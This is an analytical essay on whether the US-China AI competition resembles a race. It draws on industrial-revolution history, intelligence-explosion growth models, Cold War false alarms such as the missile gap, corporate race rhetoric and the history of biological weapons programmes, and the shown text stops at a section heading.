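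In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governments should first learn to control AI at home. The United States did this with nuclear technology. On 1 August 1946, while talks on the Baruch Plan continued, Truman signed a law that put all American production of bomb material under a civilian commission. In June 2026, by contrast, Trump signed an order that asks, but does not require, AI companies to let the government review their most powerful models 30 days before release.

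## The view that industrial revolutions are the better guide

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares AI with steam, electricity and the computer, not with the atomic bomb. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that new technology changes the balance of power slowly, as firms throughout an economy learn to use it. The country that spreads the technology furthest gains the most, even if it did little of the inventing. If he is right, the date on which China matches the best American model matters less than how many firms, hospitals and army units in each country can use AI.

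### Two accounts of how technology shifts power

Ding argues against *leading-sector theory*, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, attributes past dominance to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". According to a book review for the IMF (2024), historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized the theory. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels research institute, that the usual examples are British cotton, German chemicals, and the competition between Japan and the United States in cars and consumer electronics.

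Ding (2021) first set out his alternative in an Oxford doctoral thesis. It rests on general-purpose technologies, which keep improving as they spread and pay off fully only after people invent other things to go with them. *Engines of Power* (2021), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, uses the electric factory to show why the full payoff takes so long. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The main gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor.

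Such changes depend more on many competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Ding therefore looks at "skill infrastructure," his term for the schools, training and professional standards that produce these engineers.

A country that adopts a technology late can overtake the pioneer by spreading it through its economy faster. Suppose one country begins using a technology two years before its rival and extends it to another 2 percent of its economy each year, while the rival extends it to another 4 percent. The rival catches up four years after the pioneer began. By year ten, the rival uses the technology in 32 percent of its economy and the pioneer in 20 percent.

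### Britain and iron machinery

Leading-sector theory attributes Britain's rise to its inventions, above all in cotton. British inventors mechanized spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, and by the 1830s cotton goods made up about half of the country's exports. The theory implies that Britain's advantage came early and from a small part of its economy.

Ding thinks Britain's industrial lead came later and from many industries. In 1800, three decades after James Watt patented his steam engine, waterwheels still supplied about three times as much power to British industry as steam did. France had plenty of inventors too. Louis-Nicolas Robert invented a papermaking machine there in 1798, but Bryan Donkin, an engineer working near London, made it reliable enough for mills to use.

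Ding argues that the decisive technology was iron machinery, which spread because Britain had so many people who could build, install and repair it. Most learned as apprentices, and from the 1820s many also took evening classes at mechanics' institutes. France's École Polytechnique gave a small elite more mathematical training, often for state service.

Economic historians disagree about how broad Britain's growth was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that productivity rose quickly in only a few industries, cotton above all, which supports the leading-sector account. Peter Temin replied in 1997 that Britain also exported many other manufactures, which would have been unlikely if productivity in the rest of its industry had stagnated. The comparison with France helps Ding's argument, since both countries were inventive. But it does not isolate the effect of skills, because Britain also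 had cheaper coal and France went through a revolution and two decades of war.

### The United States, Germany and machine tools

Before 1914, German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, thanks to university-trained chemists and company laboratories. Leading-sector theory would have predicted that Germany would replace Britain as the top economic power. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, Germany had narrowly passed Britain in manufacturing by 1913, with about 15 percent of world output to Britain's 14, but the United States had 32 percent.

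American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a New Yorker summary of Ding's findings quoted by Princeton University Press. Ding attributes their success to interchangeable manufacture, in which specialized machine tools made parts so uniform that any one would fit. Gunmakers developed the method, and makers of sewing machines, then bicycles and then cars adopted it. Each new industry could buy tools and hire mechanics from the older ones.

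Colleges and engineering societies helped spread mechanical skills across American industries. An 1862 law gave the states land to pay for colleges that taught engineering and agriculture, and American engineers agreed on standards for parts such as screw threads. German technical education was excellent, but Ding thinks it did less to spread these skills across industries.

Size explains part of the American lead, because by 1913 the United States had about 97 million people and Germany 65 million. A 1998 study by Stephen Broadberry poses a harder problem for both theories. It found that American factory workers were already about twice as productive as British ones in 1870, and that the United States overtook Britain in productivity across the whole economy mainly by moving people off farms and becoming more productive in services. Leading-sector theory cannot easily explain this finding,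 which fits Ding's general point about broad growth well but not his emphasis on machine tools.

### Japan, the United States and the computer

In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and overtook American firms in semiconductor sales. Many people expected Japan to become the leading economic power, as leading-sector theory would suggest. But Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level in 1991 and fell to about 75 percent within a decade.

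Ding's explanation is that American firms made wider use of computers. American universities set up computer science departments from the 1960s and trained large numbers of software engineers. Japanese universities, which the education ministry controlled more tightly, adapted more slowly, and big companies trained many of their own programmers. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project to build advanced computers did not make up for the shortage of university-trained software engineers.

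Japan's property and stock markets also crashed around 1990, which left its banks with bad loans for years, and its workforce began to shrink. So computers cannot explain the whole slowdown. The case is still strong evidence against leading-sector theory, because Japan had the industries that were supposed to make it the leading economy.

Three cases cannot establish a general law, and Ding chose the decisive technology in each one knowing the outcome. He also tested part of his theory on a larger group of countries and found that those with better software education adopted computers faster. That supports the link between skills and adoption, but not the link between adoption and the rise of great powers.

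### A contest with no finish line

If power depends on adoption, neither the United States nor China will reach a point at which it has won the competition over AI. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) contrast this with the space race, which had an obvious end when astronauts landed on the Moon. They argue that a country could win at AI in a lasting sense only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. Politicians who promise victory rarely mean any of these. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) adds that one country may have the best model while the other puts AI in more factories, so even saying that a country leads means little unless the speaker specifies what it leads in.

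Arbel and Tokson also think inventions spread too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek's R1 soon followed OpenAI's o1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models and train their own models on them.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few technologies spread far more slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips have lasted decades, because rivals need factories and practical know-how as well as ideas. Frontier AI depends on those chips, so American firms may keep an advantage in computing power even after their methods have leaked.

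A contest without a finish line can also have lasting results. The United States became the world's largest economy in the nineteenth century and, at market exchange rates, still is. A government that adopted AI slowly because it saw no race to win could find it very hard to catch up.

People who accept Ding's theory disagree about which country is ahead. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that China is probably adopting AI faster, citing its 54 percent share of the world's new industrial robots. Ding is more doubtful. He has found that China ranks much lower in adopting technology than in inventing it, and that the United States has far more universities with researchers who publish in leading AI venues. Robots are only one use of AI, and the number of universities measures the supply of skills rather than adoption, so neither figure is enough to rank the two countries.

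Economic benefits have been slow to appear, as Ding would expect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

### China's account of missed revolutions

Chinese officials also use industrial revolutions to explain national power. In their account, China missed the revolutions that enriched the West, fell behind, and suffered a century of invasion and unequal treaties. Bairoch estimates that China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1800 to 6 percent in 1900. Xi Jinping presents the current wave of technology as a chance that China must not miss again.

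At a summit in Johannesburg in July 2018, Xi described the three past revolutions as mechanization, electrification and the spread of information technology. Those are general-purpose technologies, much like Ding's, and not single industries. In a 2014 speech to Chinese scientists, Xi argued that knowledge has little value until a society uses it, and he illustrated this with a story that also fits Ding's argument. In the early eighteenth century, the Kangxi emperor had Jesuit missionaries survey China, and they produced one of the best maps of its time. The court kept the map secret, so it did nothing for the Chinese economy, while the missionaries took their data home and published it.

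China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 reflects this view, calling for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. However, Xi also urges scientists to seize the "commanding heights" of technology, which is closer to leading-sector theory.

Chinese history offers some evidence for Ding's view. From the 1860s, Qing officials built modern arsenals and bought foreign warships, including two German battleships larger than anything in the Japanese fleet, but Japan still defeated China in 1895. China had some of the most advanced weapons of the period, but machines and technical schooling had spread much further in Japan. Technology was not the only reason for the defeat, since China's navy was also short of ammunition and badly organized.

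The official account and Ding's theory differ most on urgency. In the official account, a revolution offers a brief opportunity, and a country that hesitates will miss it. The revolutions Ding studies lasted for decades, and often the country that gained the most had started behind.

### How a small lead could keep growing

Past industrial revolutions may be a poor guide to who wins if AI systems become much better at building their successors. AI systems already help to write and test the next generation, whereas steam engines did not design better steam engines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2025 that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Leopold Aschenbrenner holds a similar view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls it the "dominance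 doctrine", according to which any lead can only grow once AI research is automated.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) offer a more cautious version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academic researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue only that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and they want governments to be able to constrain the process.

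Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a standard equation for such growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is an AI system's capability, *t* is time, *k* sets the initial speed, and *r* describes how strongly capability speeds up further progress. The percentage growth rate falls over time if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* equals 1, and rises if *r* is above 1.

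Suppose two countries start at the same capability and follow the same path, but one starts six months later. Let *k* be 1.1, a pace that would triple capability in a year if it stayed constant. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than its rival.

| Time since the leader started | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
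| 18 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 6.6 |

A lead therefore widens in relative terms only if growth is faster than exponential, which both sides of the argument often overlook. In the last column, the leader's capability would become infinite after about 22 months, which is impossible, so something would slow it down first. Ord points to one limit, the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next. Capability can head towards infinity only if that time shrinks towards zero, and a training run can now take three months or more.

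Even in the last column, the rival reaches every level just six months after the leader. A temporary gap becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop its rival, for instance by sabotaging its data centres, or to take resources that the rival needs. Arbel and Tokson's question about what winning means therefore still applies. But a leader with much better AI might be able to do what would otherwise take a war, although it would still have to avoid nuclear retaliation.

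Fast growth also weakens the argument that knowledge leaks. DeepSeek followed o1 after OpenAI had released it and shown that the approach worked. A company that kept its best AI system for research internal would give rivals less to copy, so they would have to rely more on spies or on hiring its staff.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 whether this feedback could sustain an acceleration without more researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

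return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research measures how much AI methods improve with more research effort. The index is Epoch AI's measure of capability, and 6.5 reflects how far it rises as methods become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of AI methods and research resources have each roughly tripled every year. Each extra index point must then make research at least 15 percent more productive.

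They put the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points comes to 9 percent a point. The engineers were probably exaggerating, so the real figure may be lower. But it also appears to be rising, because newer models help researchers more than older ones did.

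The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three branches of AI research that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. Using those figures in the same formula would lower the threshold to between 8 and 13 percent, and 9 percent would exceed the threshold at the bottom of that range. Chan and colleagues themselves conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably getting close.

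A shortage of computing power could still hold progress back. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, better software alone could not produce explosive progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware and electricity to be the main limits, which might help China catch up. However, they overstate China's advantage in electricity by saying that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has, when it added about a third as much. A shortage of chips rather than electricity would favour the United States.

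Progress on tests will not settle the matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that feedback can pass the critical level before anyone sees an acceleration, and that AI can improve quickly without it. Researchers would need figures from inside the companies, such as how much computing power the companies use for AI systems that do research. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the automation of AI research.

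Factories and power stations would matter even if AI research took off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an "industrial explosion", in which power could shift to the countries that build up their industry fastest. A country with a slightly worse model but a higher savings rate might then come out ahead. That outcome would resemble the history Ding describes more than the dominance doctrine, though it would happen much faster.

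### Where biotechnology fits

Biotechnology has some features of a general-purpose technology. Firms use it to make medicines, crops, food ingredients and industrial chemicals, and its tools keep improving. But most industries still don't need it, and much of the profit comes from patented drugs. For now it looks more like the German chemical industry before 1914 than like electricity.

A small lead in biotechnology is also less likely to grow without limit. Chan and colleagues note that AI can test changes to software quickly, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower, more expensive experiments. AI can suggest a new protein in minutes, but someone still has to make it, and a drug must go through years of trials in patients. Ding's point about skills applies here too, because a country needs technicians and factory staff to turn discoveries into products at scale.

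Germany's lead in dyes mattered a great deal once war began in 1914, though it had not made Germany the dominant economy. Britain ran short of dyes for uniforms and of several German medicines, while German chemical firms went on to supply the German army with explosives and poison gas. China's position in drug ingredients could likewise give it power over other countries in a crisis, even if biotechnology never transforms the whole economy.

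## The view that race comparisons mislead and provoke

Ferguson, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree about how the United States should handle an AI race, but all assume that one has begun or soon will. Other researchers doubt this and think that repeating it does harm. They make three claims that are easy to confuse: that the United States and China are not really racing, that companies and officials talk about a race because it benefits them, and that such talk can start a race. Each could be true without the others. For example, Herbert Mulliner's warnings before the naval scare of 1909 were self-serving but partly right.

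Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, worried mainly about provocation. They warned that race talk could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, but accepted that it "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitious national goals. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since come to think that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is false as well as self-serving. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his 2025 conclusion that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

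*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes past cases in which able people wrongly believed they were in a race. It does not claim that every race is imaginary. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a loop in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite those measures as proof of the race.

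Whether the United States and China are racing also depends on what "racing" means. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many people can build AI very fast even if going fast is a bad strategy for them. American and Chinese companies plainly hurry to release better models. The disputed claim is that each country would lose by slowing down, whatever the other did.

### The supposed German bomb

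The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb. The fear was mistaken, but it was reasonable because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. Many of the scientists who pressed the American government to act were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

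In June 1942, two months before the US Army set up its atomic bomb project, German leaders decided against a crash programme to build a bomb. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. German scientists continued small-scale work on reactors. They did not know they were in a race, and Heisenberg, by then a prisoner in England, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

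General Groves sent a team called the Alsos Mission to find out how close Germany was to building a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. In November 1944 its scientists found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one. Preston (2017) says the Allies became certain only shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Either way, they knew before the first test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but nearly everyone else stayed. Fear of Germany is therefore a better explanation for the project's start than for its continuation.

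The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American economic output in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl see another drawback, that the Soviet Union would have needed longer to build a bomb without American secrets to steal. They still think the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support the research, later called signing it a great mistake, but said the danger from Germany had partly justified it.

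### The bomber and missile gaps

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew ten new heavy bombers past the foreign guests, then sent them round again with eight more. American analysts soon forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 or more heavy bombers by about 1960, but the actual total was fewer than 200. American U-2 flights began to reveal the error in the summer of 1956, but by then Congress had added about $900 million to the air force budget, largely for B-52 bombers.

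Attention then turned to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in August 1957. The CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from a special intelligence estimate later that year.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
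| Summer 1961 | 50 to 100 in service |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 in service |
| Later evidence | 4 |

Belfield and Ruhl, following Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner of the time, write that the 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four. The September 1961 estimate was actually 10 to 25, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. That was still too high, but the United States had about 40 ICBMs, so the gap was in its favour.

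American analysts never agreed about the missile gap. Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles* that air force analysts thought there could be hundreds of Soviet missiles, while CIA analysts thought there were no more than a dozen. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence, but their estimates were more accurate than the official American ones. The air force had an interest in the higher number because it would operate most of the missiles built in response. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* warns that people can emphasize the top of a range of estimates for political reasons.

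Politicians made bolder claims than most analysts. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, blamed "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" for losing the "satellite missile race", in a passage quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A 1968 draft in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* concludes that the agency's estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". The agency was defending itself, but the disagreement among analysts supports its conclusion, because politicians had several estimates to choose from.

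Spy satellites showed in late 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles, but the United States kept building and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House advisers told Kennedy that 450 would do as well as the 950 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was requesting. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without "getting murdered". In 1967 he instead said that the United States would have built fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans. Both explanations may be true, since officials who knew the Soviet Union was behind could still fear that it would catch up.

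The Soviet Union tried to catch up with the United States. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, and his successors built more ICBMs than the United States had. The missile gap is therefore the best historical case of an imagined race leading to a real one, though the Soviet Union might have built a large force anyway once it could afford to.

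### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In April 1982 Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason logically and converse in ordinary language. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could dominate computing unless the United States responded. The success of Japanese chipmakers made the warning believable.

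The Japanese government spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, on the project over ten years. Its researchers built working computers with many processors but found few buyers, because ordinary machines had become faster and cheaper in the meantime. Specialists could see by the late 1980s that the project would miss its main goals. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

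The Pentagon's DARPA began a programme called Strategic Computing in 1983, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a battle-management system. The vehicle followed roads slowly at a test site in Colorado before DARPA dropped it. But the programme also paid for useful research on speech recognition and parallel computing. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research, partly so that American firms could work together against Japanese competition.

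Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), trace the American programme largely to Robert Kahn, a DARPA official who wanted a big push in computing for its own sake. The Japanese challenge helped persuade Congress to fund it. The American response did not set off a spiral like the one in missiles, because Japan was an ally and better American computers did not threaten its security.

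### How companies have used the China race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces technology companies' use of the race argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data. He said restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

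Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he told the president in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and Transformer reports that it now manages more than $1.5 billion.

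The race argument has been most common in debates over regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes how the argument is used to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to call for public support for large AI projects. OpenAI has used it to ask for access to copyrighted material.

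This is good evidence that companies cited the race with China and often stood to gain from doing so. It is weaker evidence that the argument decided policy, or that the people making it were insincere. Axios, as cited by Transformer, reported that members of President Biden's staff talked in private about keeping China from winning, which suggests that they believed the argument. Companies also cite the race in support of opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls to preserve the American lead, while Nvidia has argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

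Some of the critics also have connections that bear on their independence. Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research institutes that Transformer links to Biden's policy on China. Transformer's article draws on a study that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written several of the other leading critiques. Transformer discloses both connections. Several articles by overlapping groups of authors provide less confirmation than the same number of independent ones, though neither connection makes the evidence wrong.

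### What China appears to want

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing towards AGI. They report that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near, that its leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government mostly wanted firms to adopt AI, so that the economy would rely less on cheap exports. The targets in the "AI Plus" plan fit this description.

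Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how officials saw the economy and China's position in technology. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would have little reason to keep returning to control.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China was still not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that neither country has imposed the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Secrecy can itself be a clue, as it was in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Chinese AI companies still publish many of their models and methods, although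 a company could publish its older work and keep its best work secret.

Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot have both made it their aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu named superintelligence as his company's eventual goal. The research therefore supports the conclusion that, through 2025 at least, the Chinese government was mostly trying to spread AI, while several of the country's leading companies were trying to build AGI with far fewer chips than their American rivals. This is a narrower conclusion than that China is not racing.

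### The case for taking race warnings seriously

China's ambitions are real. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2024 the government set up its third large fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Chinese military planners have written for years about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would speed up command and guide weapons. Wang's claim about spending is harder to defend. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was about twelve times as high in the United States as in China, though this leaves out military budgets and much of the Chinese state's spending.

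Kahl, a former Pentagon official, says there are several AI races at once, and that China is close behind in some and ahead in others. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls all talk of a race a fiction. It is less effective against Ó hÉigeartaigh, who mainly disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence so that it can dominate the world.

The critics' evidence is also dated. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl dismissed "frothier" warnings of an AI gap by pointing to American strength in chips, research and talent. About a year later, Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compared the same fears to the missile gap and put Chinese language models one to three years behind American ones. Epoch more recently estimated an average lag of seven months. Fears in 2022 that China would soon overtake the United States were probably mistaken, but it was right to expect the gap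 to narrow considerably.

Rivals do sometimes race in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and underestimating them also carries risks. Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, objected that people remembered the missile gap but forgot the underestimates that followed. He compared 51 American forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. In 42 of them, even the highest figure was too low. In 1965, McNamara told an interviewer that there was no sign of the Soviet Union seeking a nuclear force as large as America's, but within about five years it had more ICBMs than the United States.

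Wohlstetter added that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen almost continuously since its high of 1956 to 1961, which is hard to reconcile with an uncontrolled arms race. But those were the years of the bomber and missile gaps, so his figures may also show how much those two false alarms cost.

A government that could be wrong in either direction has to compare the two mistakes. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible, and point out that a government can influence what its opponent does. Let *L* be the loss if a rival races and meets no response, *l* the smaller loss if it meets a build-up, and *C* the cost of the build-up. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races if there is no build-up, and *q* the chance if there is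 one. Building up makes sense if

*C* + *ql* < *pL*

Suppose *L* is 100, *l* is 40 and *C* is 10. If the chance of a race is 20 percent with or without a build-up, the build-up is just worth it, because the expected loss is 18 with it and 20 without it. If the build-up raises the chance to 50 percent, the expected loss with it rises to 30, and waiting is better. But if the chance was already 90 percent, the build-up is worth it even if it makes the race certain, because the expected loss is 50 with it and 90 without it. Provocation therefore matters most when a rival is undecided, as Rendall and colleagues believe China is. They also think a race would make people more likely to lose control of AI altogether, which would add to *C* and harm the winner too.

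### Whether talk of a race can start one

Liu and Widder compared what American officials, Chinese state media and users of the discussion sites Reddit and Zhihu wrote about DeepSeek. American officials took its use of Nvidia chips as a sign that export controls were leaking, while Chinese state media saw a failed blockade. DeepSeek's R1 model had needed much less computing power than people expected, but neither government stopped believing in building on a large scale. This is good evidence that people fit new events into a story they already accept. But the study covers only what people wrote, so it cannot show that the story changed how much anyone spent.

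To show that rhetoric caused a build-up, a researcher would first need evidence that the alarm came before the plans. Strategic Computing partly fails this test, because Kahn wanted a large programme before alarm over Japan helped him fund it. The researcher would also want private papers in which officials give the rival as their reason. The American chip controls of 2022 meet this second test better, since officials spoke of China in private as well as in public, though they also had narrower military reasons.

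Another test is whether a build-up slows when the alarm proves false, as it should if fear of a rival is driving it. The Manhattan Project did not slow down after November 1944, nor did the Minuteman programme shrink to match the Soviet force after September 1961. By then there were other motives, including the war with Japan and the politics of Congress. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, similarly describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competition in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

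In AI, profit is the motive hardest to separate from rivalry with China. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of investment to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive lead. But American companies also compete with one another for customers, and might spend as much if China had no AI industry. Researchers could compare what executives tell Congress with what they tell shareholders. If executives mention China mainly to Congress and customer demand mainly to shareholders, the spending is probably commercial and companies mostly use the race to argue for favourable rules.

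American talk of a race may have done little on its own to provoke China, which was responding to what American and British companies had achieved or what the American government had done. China set up its first large chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American chip controls. Its 2017 AI plan followed the victory of AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, over one of the world's best Go players. Since 2022 China has responded to American restrictions with its own, in what the Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls a "snowball effect". According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chip controls were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it.

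Biotechnology offers a rough comparison with AI, because American officials began to describe it as a race later and have restricted it less. China's drug industry was already growing quickly before the race talk began, helped by 2015 reforms that sped up the approval of new medicines, so the talk cannot have caused that growth.

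## What the history of biological weapons implies for biotechnology

Rivalry in biotechnology takes three forms. States may secretly build biological weapons, which use disease or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. Countries also compete for commercial and scientific leadership, mostly in public and often to each other's benefit, since an American patient can take a Chinese drug. The third contest is over how far anyone should go in altering human beings, and scientists and regulators influence it more than armies do. The weapons contest has the longest history and best shows the effects of great-power rivalry.

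### State programmes to 1945

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war but allowed states to develop and stockpile them. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, the American specialists Cross and Carus (2025) count seven states with biological weapons programmes between the world wars, and only about two dozen programmes since 1900. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon.

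Fear of a rival was one motive for developing biological weapons. During the Second World War the Allies wanted to be able to retaliate if Germany used them, and they thought German work was more advanced than it was. Hitler had forbidden offensive research, although the SS continued some against his orders. Western governments seem to have had no idea how large Japan's programme was. Japan became the only state to use biological weapons on a large scale, against the Chinese.

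Cross and Carus doubt that fear of rivals was usually decisive. Scientific advisers such as Frederick Banting in Canada and George Merck in the United States promoted biological weapons with only a vague idea of how an army would use them. Cross and Carus think American officials used poor intelligence about Germany to justify a programme that the intelligence had not prompted. Poland's motive in the 1930s is unclear. The country may have been responding to a suspected Soviet programme or preparing to resist an occupying army.

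### The American renunciation of 1969

The United States expanded its programme after the war. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons and do only defensive research. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) calls the decision "highly unusual and unanticipated". The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities, although no treaty required this and no rival had promised to do the same.

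The historian Susan Wright suggests that Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons may have been a compromise, in which he made a concession to critics of American policy by giving up the weapons with the least military value but kept the herbicides and tear gas that American forces were using in Vietnam. He also had nuclear weapons and, according to his speechwriter William Safire, said in private that he would use them to answer a germ attack.

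Biological weapons could work despite their low military value. Cross and Carus name the United States as one of only two countries known to have developed the means to use them on a large scale. American officials also worried that the weapons would give smaller countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. A country with a large nuclear arsenal had much to gain if everyone gave up biological weapons. The 1969 decision is good evidence that a great power can disarm alone during a bitter rivalry, but only when it has other weapons it prefers.

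### A treaty without inspectors

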